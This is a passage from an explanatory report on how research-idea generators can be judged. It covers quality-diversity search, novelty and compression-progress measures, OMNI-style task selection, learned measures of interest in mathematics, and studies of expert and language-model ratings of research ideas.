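5. Measure the copy's features and quality. If its cell is empty, or if it is better than the present occupant, it takes the cell.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the time or computing budget runs out.

MAP-Elites can be applied to the four ways of estimating past road salt from earlier in this report, with their usefulness scores as the measure of quality and the type of evidence as the only feature. The pond mud (6) gets the cell for natural deposits, and the interviews (5) get the cell for human memory. The museum boots (3) and the rusty bridges (4) both belong in the cell for manufactured objects, which goes to the bridges because they score higher. MAP-Elites therefore discards the boots and keeps the interviews, because no other idea uses human memory, whereas Pareto dominance kept the boots and discarded the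 interviews.

The algorithm compares candidates only within a cell, and each comparison only has to determine which of the two is better. Pairwise judgments could therefore replace numerical scores, although if the judge's preferences were circular, the ideas in a cell might keep replacing one another forever.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to detect patterns in both halves of an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and by how far they divided into separate modules. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than a conventional evolutionary search, an earlier quality-diversity algorithm and random sampling. Its best network also tended to be better than that of the conventional search, even though the conventional search looked only for the best network. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary.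 When they traced the ancestry of four good networks, they found that the ancestors were often in distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if stepping stones look unlike the final result.

An archive of this kind can also become useful when circumstances change. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to collect ways of walking for a six-legged robot. They measured quality by speed, and the features were the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each leg, the grid had 15,625 cells, and a simulation filled about 13,000 of them.

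The researchers then damaged the real robot, in one case by removing two legs. The robot tried a promising gait from the archive, measured its speed, and revised its predictions for similar gaits before choosing the next one. Across four kinds of damage, it typically found a workable gait after 8 trials and 66 seconds. It then walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. Without the archive, a search over the 36 settings that control the robot's movements found no working gait.

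When the robot lost a leg, only a few of the gaits that had looked fast in simulation still worked well. A search that had kept just the fastest gait could easily have been left with none that worked. This is a good reason to keep different ideas even when they aren't the best. But Cully and colleagues could simulate millions of gaits and measure the speed of each. A loop that generates research ideas has no such test, so it still needs a critic to judge which of two similar ideas is more useful.

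### New to whom?

Sparseness depends on features that a person chose, but other measures of novelty depend on what a learner already knows. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews several of them.

The simplest measure of novelty is *rarity*, by which something is interesting if the learner has seldom met it. This works when the learner can meet everything several times. It gives little guidance when there are more possible things than anyone could meet, as with ideas, because almost every idea is equally rare. The learner then has to group similar ideas together, and what counts as rare depends on how it groups them.

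Rewarding *prediction error* favors observations the learner did not expect. If the learner gave an observation $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the error is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. An event with a probability of one half has an error of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth has an error of 3 bits. This measure fails on random noise, which is unpredictable but contains nothing to learn. A learner rewarded for prediction error may settle in front of a television that shows only static, which researchers call the *noisy TV problem*. Similarly, an idea generator rewarded this way might string words together at random.

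*Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation changes the learner's beliefs. If the learner gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$ beforehand and $p(h \mid x)$ afterwards, the surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

$$S(x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h \mid x)}{p(h)}$$

For example, a learner thinks it equally likely that a coin is fair or has two heads. If the coin lands heads, the probability of two heads rises to two thirds, and the surprise is 0.08 bits. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the surprise is 1 bit. Every later toss still has a prediction error of 1 bit, but the surprise is 0 because the learner's beliefs about the coin no longer change.

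*Learning progress* is how much a learner improves at a chosen task. Suppose a learner watches three screens and tries to predict whether each new pixel will be black or white. The table shows its average error on pixels it hasn't seen, in bits per pixel, before and after an hour of study.

| Screen | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
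| Unfamiliar pattern with a hidden rule | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Blank screen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before a learner has spent an hour studying random static and a pattern that follows a rule, its prediction error is about the same for both. Afterwards, the error is higher for the static, so ranking by prediction error puts the static first. Ranking by learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls, favors the pattern until the learner has mastered the rule.

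The use of new pixels matters. If the learner memorised 1,000 pixels of static and then took a test on the same pixels, its error would fall from 1 to 0, which looks like excellent progress. *Compression progress* closes this loophole by adding the length of the learner's model to the length of the data:

$$\text{progress} = \left[L(M) + L(D \mid M)\right]_{\text{before}} - \left[L(M) + L(D \mid M)\right]_{\text{after}}$$

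Here $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to describe the data given the model. Suppose the model starts at 0 bits. Memorising the static only moves 1,000 bits from the second term to the first, so progress is 0. Now suppose the pattern's rule takes 200 bits to write down, and describing its errors across 1,000 pixels takes another 100. The total falls from 1,000 bits to 300, so progress is 700.

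All of these measures depend on what the learner currently knows, so a critic can't determine in advance what will score well. None of them measures usefulness, so the rule behind a pattern can be hard to find and satisfying to learn but have no use.

### Choosing what to learn next

Herrmann and Schmidhuber start from a practical drawback of learning progress and compression progress. A system can calculate these measures only after it has spent effort learning from something. A system that chooses its own problems has far too many candidates to study them all, so it needs to estimate beforehand how much it could still learn from each one.

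An obvious remedy is to train a second model to predict learning progress, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber give three reasons why this is difficult. The right answer keeps changing, because a topic becomes boring once the learner has mastered it. Obtaining each training example may take a whole round of learning. And when a model improves after studying thousands of items, it is hard to tell which of them helped. Another option is to ask a language model what people would find interesting, but a machine may not learn anything from material that teaches a person something new.

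Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose looking at when progress last occurred. They treat everything the learner knows, together with the new object, as one string of bits, which captures whether the object helps explain what the learner already knows. They then consider how the string's shortest description shrinks as the learner is allowed to use more complex models. The length stays level for a while and drops whenever a more complex model reveals a new regularity. They ask how likely another drop is, given the curve the learner has seen so far.

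The answer comes from counting strings. Suppose that the shortest description of a string has $k$ bits and that $m$ of them describe its structure, which means the last drop comes when the model reaches $m$ bits. The other $k - m$ bits are free to vary, so there are roughly $2^{k-m}$ strings of this kind. Strings with a later last drop have more structure and fewer free bits, so there are fewer of them. If the last drop came at $\hat{m}$ and the learner has now reached $t$ without another, then

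$$P(\text{another drop}) \approx \frac{2^{k-t}}{2^{k-\hat{m}}} = 2^{-(t-\hat{m})}$$

Herrmann and Schmidhuber call $t - \hat{m}$ the *stagnation length*. Each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance of further progress. After 5 bits it is about 1 in 32, and after 10 about 1 in 1,000. The full theorem includes a correction that depends on the length of the data, so these figures are a better guide to how fast the chance falls than to its size.

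The size and number of earlier drops hardly affect the result, so on this theory a small recent discovery is a better sign than a large one made long ago. This conflicts with the usual practice in machine learning, where systems that choose their own tasks mostly use the size of the latest improvement.

The result also depends on where the strings come from. The calculation above assumes that all strings of the same length are equally likely. If the strings are instead the output of randomly typed programs, regularities are more common. The chance of another drop still falls exponentially, but it is always higher. With 20 bits left between the current shortest description and the complexity already searched, another drop is about 19 times as likely, and the expected progress is about 95 times as great. Under a third assumption, the *speed prior*, which favours strings that short programs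 can produce quickly, the chance of another drop is almost zero because any regularity would probably have turned up already.

The theory measures effort on a scale that no computer can follow. When Herrmann and Schmidhuber translate the complexity of models into running time, they use the busy beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. They therefore also tested the idea with ordinary running times in three very simple systems, each of which can in principle carry out any computation:

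- *2-Tag systems* repeatedly remove symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. The researchers ran about 120 million programs.
- *Rule 110* updates a row of black and white cells according to each cell's neighbours. They ran about 34 million starting patterns on a row of 512 cells.
- *Brainfuck* is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven. They ran about 2.3 billion programs.

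Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. Whenever several programs produced the same output, the researchers recorded how the shortest known description of that output shrank as the programs were given more time. In all three systems, the longer a description had gone without shrinking, the less it shrank afterwards on average. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in theory, particularly for Rule 110, where programs need some time before they produce anything complex.

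These experiments confirm that the pattern also appears at realistic running times, but the programs were tiny and their outputs had no subject matter, so research topics may behave differently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter in fields such as biology and climate science, where each discovery tends to reveal further puzzles and a long run of discoveries seldom ends abruptly. Breakthroughs after a long stagnation are rare in their theory but possible.

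A day-dreaming loop could record when each topic last produced something new and draw more pairs from topics with recent finds. If it dropped the other topics completely, it would miss old problems that become solvable only when an idea arrives from elsewhere. The loop combines distant concepts at random in order to find such links.

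## Learning what people find interesting

A machine that seeks novelty or learning progress can end up on tasks that no person would bother with. A robot in a simulated kitchen, for example, could go on learning to arrange the cutlery in slightly new positions forever. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) doubt that a hand-written formula can exclude all such tasks, because a system that tries to raise a measure of interest tends to find dull ways of raising it. They propose using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting instead. Its training text contains many remarks by people about what they find interesting or boring, so it may be able to predict their judgement even though nobody can define what makes a task interesting.

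### A language model as the judge of interest

The first version of OMNI chooses from a fixed list of tasks:

1. Test the agent on the tasks from time to time, and measure how much its success rate on each has recently changed. A falling rate counts too, so that the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. Give each task a weight that grows with this change.
3. Show a language model which tasks the agent already does well, and ask which of the others people would find interesting to learn next.
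4. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
5. Draw the next training tasks at random, in proportion to their weights.

If two tasks have the same weight after step 2 and the language model labels only one of them interesting, the agent will practise that one 1,000 times as often. The model's answer is a yes or no, which the system immediately turns into a number.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, in which an agent moves between rooms and follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

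| How the system chose tasks | Interesting Crafter tasks learned, out of 15 | Average success on those 15 | BabyAI tasks learned, out of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 52% | 4 |
| Learning progress and the language model | 14 | 78% | 8 |

The language model helped even when the evaluation included the boring Crafter tasks. With it, the agent learned 82 of the 105 possible tasks, compared with 55 using learning progress alone.

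In both games, the language model did almost as well as an "oracle" built to identify the interesting tasks correctly. But the researchers had made the boring tasks by repeating interesting ones, or in further tests by combining or rewording them. The experiments therefore confirm that a language model can recognise these kinds of redundancy. They don't test whether it would recognise a task that looks pointless but later proves essential, like the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull.

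### Inventing the tasks as well

A fixed list eventually runs out. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, use language models to invent the tasks and write a program for each one. Their system trains a simulated robot that can drive, turn and jump:

1. Pick a task at random from the archive and retrieve the tasks most similar to it, including some that the robot failed to learn.
2. Show these to a language model and ask for a new task that is interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
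3. Have a language model write the code for the task, which includes a simulated world, a reward function and a test of success.
4. Retrieve the archived tasks most similar to the new one, and ask a language model whether the new one is interestingly different. If it isn't, discard it.
5. Train the robot on the task, starting from what it learned on the most similar task it has mastered.
6. If the robot passes the test of success, add the task to the archive. If it doesn't, revise the code and try again a few times, then store the task as a failure.

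Faldor and colleagues compare step 4 to a researcher checking the literature after having an idea. The generator receives only a few old tasks at a time, so it can't check whether the archive already contains something very similar.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross it too. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

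To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed either the archive or the judgement of interest. They measured variety by converting each task's description and code into a point on a plane, dividing the plane into a grid and counting the occupied cells. They ran each version three times, assuming that the robot would master every task, and the full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. In five more runs of each version with real training, the full system also produced more tasks that the robot could solve and that a language model rated as interesting.

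The second measure favours the full system, because a language model's opinion determines both which tasks are selected and which are counted. Counting cells avoids this problem, but it measures only how different the tasks are, not whether they are more worthwhile.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of step 4, because the version without a judgement of interest lacked both this check and the request for interesting tasks in step 2. The request may matter more, since in one run with real training the check rejected only 1 task, while the robot learned 16 and failed at 6.

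Although the system has no fixed list of goals, the robot learns each task from an ordinary scalar reward. The separate test of success matched the judgements of 50 human participants 72.7% of the time, so the archive may contain tasks that the robot never mastered.

### Worth learning for whom?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber objected to using human interest because something new to a person may teach a machine nothing. OMNI avoids part of this problem by measuring the agent's own learning progress, so it stops choosing tasks the agent has already mastered, even if people find them interesting.

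OMNI has no protection against the opposite mistake, which is to neglect a long series of exercises that might benefit a machine but that any person would find tedious. It would practise them a thousand times less often than their learning progress warranted. Crafter is a weak test of this, since people designed the game and its sequence of tools. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a language model might be a good judge of what is interesting, even beyond human experience, if it drew on a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave this to future research.

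The objection matters less when a system produces ideas for people. If human researchers will read the output of a day-dreaming loop, the critic needs to predict what they will find interesting, whether or not the machine learns anything from that output.

### Rules of interest in mathematics

Mathematics is a good field for testing such predictions because results have explicit statements and proofs, and mathematicians leave records of which results they consider important. Some of the earliest automated critics of ideas were also built for mathematics. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, the Automated Mathematician, which explored elementary set theory and number theory. According to Gangloff's *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), AM's hand-written rules rated a concept by features such as the number of its examples and its links to concepts that already had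 high ratings. These ratings determined what AM explored next, and it rediscovered the prime numbers. Lenat's later system EURISKO could also revise its own rules.

AM relied on 243 rules of thumb that a person had devised. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such rules instead. Their system starts with a few definitions and builds new ones with fixed operations. For example, it can use multiplication to define "x divides y" as "some number z satisfies y = x × z". Another operation can then count the divisors of a number. The system also proposes conjectures, which a theorem prover tries to settle.

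The possible concepts multiply so quickly that the system needs a measure of interest to choose which to develop. Each measure is a Python program that takes a concept and the theory so far, and returns a number. A method called EvoAbstract evolves these programs:

1. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new program guides several attempts to build a theory, with 60 seconds for each attempt.
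3. The program's score is the average number of items it rediscovers from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems in an introductory textbook on number theory.
4. Every eight rounds, a language model picks out useful pieces of code from the best programs for later programs to reuse.

The researchers made a similar list of 67 items for a finite field, a number system that here has only 27 elements. The table shows how many items each measure found on average.

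| Measure of interest | Number theory, starting from arithmetic | Number theory, starting from zero and "add one" | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 5.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Fewest steps to construct | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Evolution without step 4 | 22.4 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 24.0 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Novelty alone did little better than chance. Counting the steps needed to construct a concept was the best of the hand-written measures, and evolution more than doubled its results in two of the three settings. The reusable code gave no consistent benefit. The best result covered only about 13% of the textbook list, and some of the best programs scored the concept of equality too highly, which produced many empty statements.

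EvoAbstract's list is also a fixed objective, because it rewards programs only for finding concepts already in the textbook. A program that led to a new concept as fruitful as primality would get no reward for it.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff learned a measure of interest from choices that mathematicians had made for their own purposes. The main source was Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean with 237,115 hand-written theorems. Mathematicians can single out a theorem there in three ways:

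- *Marked*: the documentation of its file lists it as a main result. There are 3,205 of these.
- *Listed*: it appears on one of four curated lists, which include a list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- *Named*: a comment calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

These groups overlap very little. Gangloff described each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute as soon as somebody has proved it. Some concern the statement, such as its length, its hypotheses, how much its wording surprises a language model and how much it differs from earlier results. Others concern the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results beneath it and the range of subfields those results come from. The measure of interest is

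$$I(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(x)$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is theorem $x$'s percentile on feature $k$ among the theorems in its subfield, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature. Gangloff fitted the weights to separate the theorems that mathematicians had singled out from the rest, and tested them on files that had played no part in the fitting.

For comparison, a judge model with 32 billion parameters rated each theorem from 0 ("a routine technical lemma") to 9 ("a famous landmark theorem") without seeing the theorem's name. The table covers pairs of theorems from the same subfield, where mathematicians had singled out only one of the two, and shows how often each method ranked that one higher. Random ranking would score 0.5.

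| Method | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later results use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge model, given the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

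A score of 0.783 is far above chance, but a critic that accepted only the top few theorems would still make many mistakes. In a subfield with 10,000 ordinary theorems, about 2,170 would on average rank above a randomly chosen main result.

The comparison with the judge model is slightly unfair, because the features include information about the proof. When Gangloff also gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, the judge did about as well as the features on marked and named theorems, and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey, which no program could work out from the theorem alone.

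The judge didn't seem to rely on having seen the papers in training. In a separate test, it had to pick out the results that authors stated in their introductions, and it did slightly better on papers that appeared after its release than on older ones.

Adding information about later use hardly changed the predictions from the 15 features. This is encouraging for an automated system, which has to judge a result before anybody has used it. But the system would still need a proof, because features of the statement alone did poorly. On ordinary papers from 2010 to 2018, they scored only 0.529 at picking out the results that appear in the introduction, while the judge scored 0.669. Most ideas from a day-dreaming loop would come without a proof, so features like these might add little to a judge model's opinion.

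### One taste or many?

Gangloff also tested whether the people who write documentation, compile lists and name theorems value the same things. A single model covered all three groups, with one set of shared weights and a small correction for each group. The share of a group's signal that the shared weights carry is

$$s = \frac{\text{score with the shared weights} - 0.5}{\text{score with the group's own weights} - 0.5}$$

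For marked theorems, the two scores are 0.758 and 0.783, so the share is 0.258 / 0.283, or 91%. The share is 98% for named theorems and 99% for listed ones.

The shared weights favour theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, rest on deep chains of results from several subfields and differ from earlier results. They penalise statements to which a general language model assigns low probability. Separate weights for algebra, probability and the other subfields didn't improve the predictions. Individual authors have their own tastes, which remain fairly stable from one half of their papers to the other, but these differences are small compared with what they share.

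The 91% to 99% figures apply only to the part of interest that the features can detect. None of the features directly measures the elegance of a proof, for example, which mathematicians might disagree about. All three groups also belong to the community around one library. In Metamath, a library with a different logic and different contributors, the shared weights predicted which theorems were on a list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath (0.769 against 0.778). But for results whose names don't come from a person, such as the commutative law, the shared weights scored 0.416, which is worse than guessing.

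### Can interest be scored after all?

Gangloff's evaluator is a weighted sum that gives every theorem one number. It predicts much of what mathematicians single out, and does about as well as a language model, which counts against the claim that nobody can score interest. The result is consistent with the weaker claim that no single hand-picked measure is enough. Every feature did worse alone than in combination, and each has obvious exceptions. For example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, while a routine calculation can be very long.

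The result doesn't show that mathematicians judge by a weighted sum, either. Gangloff assumed this form and didn't compare it with rules such as minimum standards or strict priorities. The sum also ranks every pair of theorems, including pairs a mathematician would decline to compare. And the people who wrote Mathlib weren't trying to raise this score, whereas a generator trained on the score would be optimized to raise it.

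The score is least reliable for choosing between similar candidates. Gangloff took 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of them, such as special cases and weaker versions. After Gangloff removed features that drew on the surrounding text, which partly revealed the answer, the remaining features ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. Some of this small advantage came from learning how the language model wrote its variants. When Gangloff fitted the weights without special cases and removed the features that most directly revealed how a variant had been built, the weights gave a special case a higher score than the real theorem 84% of the time. An idea generator often has to choose between similar candidates, such as two versions of the tree-ring method.

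New definitions are also hard to evaluate. The features scored 0.609 at identifying the definitions that Mathlib's documentation lists as main ones, compared with 0.549 for the judge and 0.677 for later use. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it lets them do, which nobody can tell from its form. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep new definitions provisionally and evaluate them after trying to prove things with them.

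Gangloff acknowledges that being singled out is also an imperfect sign of interest. Results by well-known authors attract more citations. A theorem is usually named after the first person to state or prove it, even if somebody else later found a cleaner version. A curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach, and papers may cite a dull lemma because their proofs need it. Interesting results in little-read papers go unnoticed. The people who maintain libraries and lists may be more conservative than other mathematicians, and the data don't represent applied mathematics.

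Gangloff argues that these distortions affect different groups. An author's fame, for example, influences citations and names but not which theorems a Mathlib file lists as its main results. A pattern that appears in all three groups is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion. This is a good argument against particular biases, but it doesn't rule out a bias that the whole community shares.

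### What should the critic reward?

Mathematicians have long trusted the solution of a famous problem as a sign of importance. The 25 Fields medallists who signed the declaration of September 2026 were worried about this sign. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

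Tao and the other signatories describe famous problems as landmarks against which mathematicians could measure their understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify it, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. Years of work on problems also taught people to form new questions and ideas. The signatories fear that much of this will be lost if AI companies rush out solutions without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work. Solving problems was a good proxy for understanding as long as people could hardly solve them without gaining understanding.

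Gangloff's weights have a related weakness. Other things being equal, a theorem scores higher if its proof is long relative to its statement. When people write the proofs, length is often a sign that a result was hard to reach. But a machine can produce needlessly long proofs, and a shorter, clearer proof could lower the theorem's score even though it would be progress by the medallists' standard.

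Mathematicians want different things from their subject. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) profiles Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year and wasn't one of the 25 signatories. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, though he also worries that the field is in jeopardy.

In his reply to the declaration, Timothy Nguyen argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, so a verified machine proof adds to their tools even before anyone understands it. This is a strong argument for accepting such proofs, but it doesn't help a critic decide which ones deserve a mathematician's attention.

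In the other reply that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they produce, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at the same thing. His point also applies to critics that learn from human choices. If authors choose what to emphasise partly to get published, a critic trained on their introductions will learn that habit along with their taste.

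Tao had already called for a discussion of the field's goals and values at a congress in July, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). The declaration doesn't propose a way to measure understanding. The signatories describe signs of understanding, such as a simpler proof or a place in a textbook, but these may take decades to appear, so a critic could learn from them only by studying old results.

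## How well people and models judge research ideas

A new research idea has no proof or citations for a critic to examine. Psychologists usually score the creativity of ideas by averaging the ratings of several experts. Teresa Amabile introduced this method, the *consensual assessment technique*, in 1982. The experts rate each idea independently, using their knowledge of the field rather than a list of criteria. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, call the technique psychology's gold standard for rating creativity as a whole.

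### How far judges agree

Averaging helps because individual judges are unreliable. If the ratings of any two experts correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ experts should correlate with the average of another $k$ experts at

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the ratings of two individual experts correlate at $r = 0.3$, the average ratings of two panels correlate at 0.63 with four experts per panel and 0.81 with ten. But averaging cancels only the errors that experts don't share.

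Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, compared individuals' originality ratings with those of an expert panel. They asked 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate students' solutions to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. At least three trained engineers had already rated each solution. The individuals' ratings correlated with the panel's at 0.44, or 0.47 if they first saw three examples with ratings. Two small language models' ratings correlated more strongly with the panel's, at 0.60 and 0.67 without examples and 0.74 and 0.76 with them.

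The models were worse than people at distinguishing between different qualities. All the judges also rated how clever, uncommon and remote from everyday ideas each solution was. People's ratings of these qualities correlated with one another and with originality at 0.45 to 0.67, while some of the models' correlations reached 0.99 after the models were given examples. A system that uses such a model to produce several values may therefore get nearly the same value several times.

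The purpose of an idea affects how much weight people give to its usefulness when they judge its creativity. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues had 121 people rate the novelty, usefulness and creativity of 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe, and of 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities. They then calculated how much novelty and usefulness each contributed to a person's creativity ratings. For the household objects, the average weights were 0.48 for novelty and 0.08 for usefulness. For the city projects they were 0.38 and 0.24, so novelty had the larger weight in both cases.

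These raters, who weren't town planners, were judging creativity, not whether a city should pay for the project. The question people are asked affects how they judge ideas. When Lopez-Persem and colleagues asked people how much they *liked* ideas, adequacy counted slightly more than originality.

### Rating ideas, then carrying them out

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared specialists' research ideas with those of a language model much weaker than today's. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, who each proposed a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as bias or factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. One author also picked a third set by hand from the agent's proposals.

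A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts could tell human proposals from the agent's only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the proposals came from.

The reviewers gave the human proposals an average of 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, the agent's top-ranked proposals 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. Differences in feasibility were too small to be conclusive. The human writers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas.

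The reviewers often disagreed with one another. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked how often one group's scores predicted which ideas the other would place near the top or bottom. The predictions were right 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 66.0% for complete papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021, and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR, a similar conference, in 2024. The best judge model agreed with the reviewers of the ideas 53.3% of the time.

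In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the agent's. They assigned each researcher a random idea within that person's preferred topics. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which four or five new reviewers scored without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the agent.

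| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended with lower scores on all four, but none of these final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated the agent's proposals, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

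Although the average for human ideas held steady, the proposals' scores were of little use for deciding which idea to try first. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was only 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for the agent's. With so few ideas, the true correlation could still be moderate.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed that its experiments would succeed, and judged the paper that would result. Those who read the finished paper could see whether the method beat simpler ones, whether the comparison was fair and how much computing it used. Changes made while carrying out the projects explain only a little of the drop. In six of the agent's projects, the researchers replaced a costly human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving these six out didn't change the result.

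The fall in novelty scores is stranger, because running an experiment doesn't make a method less new. A full paper may make similar work easier to recognise, or a disappointing result may make the idea seem less original. In either case, the first novelty scores measured something besides difference from earlier research.

### Measuring novelty in text

A program can measure novelty more cheaply than a panel of experts. Researchers have tried at least five approaches:

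- *Word overlap* counts how much of a text consists of phrases that already appear on the web. An old idea in new words looks new.
- *Surprise to a language model* is usually given as *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the average prediction error per token in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Clumsy writing can raise it as well as originality.
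- *Distance in meaning* uses a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. It can detect a paraphrase, but only of something in the comparison set.
- *Comparison with retrieved papers* searches the literature and has a model or person compare the idea with what turns up. It depends on the search finding the right paper.
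- *A judge model without a search* can recognise only earlier work that it remembers.

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested word overlap, perplexity, a judge model and a measure of how often texts repeat common grammatical patterns. In each of three fields, they compared examples that people considered more creative with examples that people considered less creative. They used story plots by people and by language models, solutions to practical problems that used objects in unusual and usual ways, and 513 papers that ICLR had accepted and 513 it had rejected. They grouped the papers by their scores for soundness and presentation so that these would not explain the difference. The table gives the average for the more creative examples first.

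| Measure | Stories | Problem-solving | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases not found on the web (higher is more original) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher is more original) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common grammatical pattern (lower is more original) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Judge model's rating (higher is more creative) | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

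For stories, three of the four measures match people's judgments, but perplexity gives the opposite result. For practical problems, only the judge model clearly rates the unusual solutions higher. For research papers, word overlap and the judge model show no difference, and perplexity shows hardly any. Accepted papers use common grammatical patterns less often, but are slightly more repetitive on another measure of grammar.

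The research result is limited because conference acceptance is only a rough sign of novelty. But the judge model was also unreliable, giving consistent answers only 40% of the time when Lu and colleagues asked it about the same example three times. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related evidence that, compared with expert reviews, reviews by language models concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty.

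Lu and colleagues didn't test distance in meaning, which Si and colleagues had used in 2024 to remove duplicates. Their agent produced 4,000 short ideas per topic. They measured the similarity of two ideas by the cosine of the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

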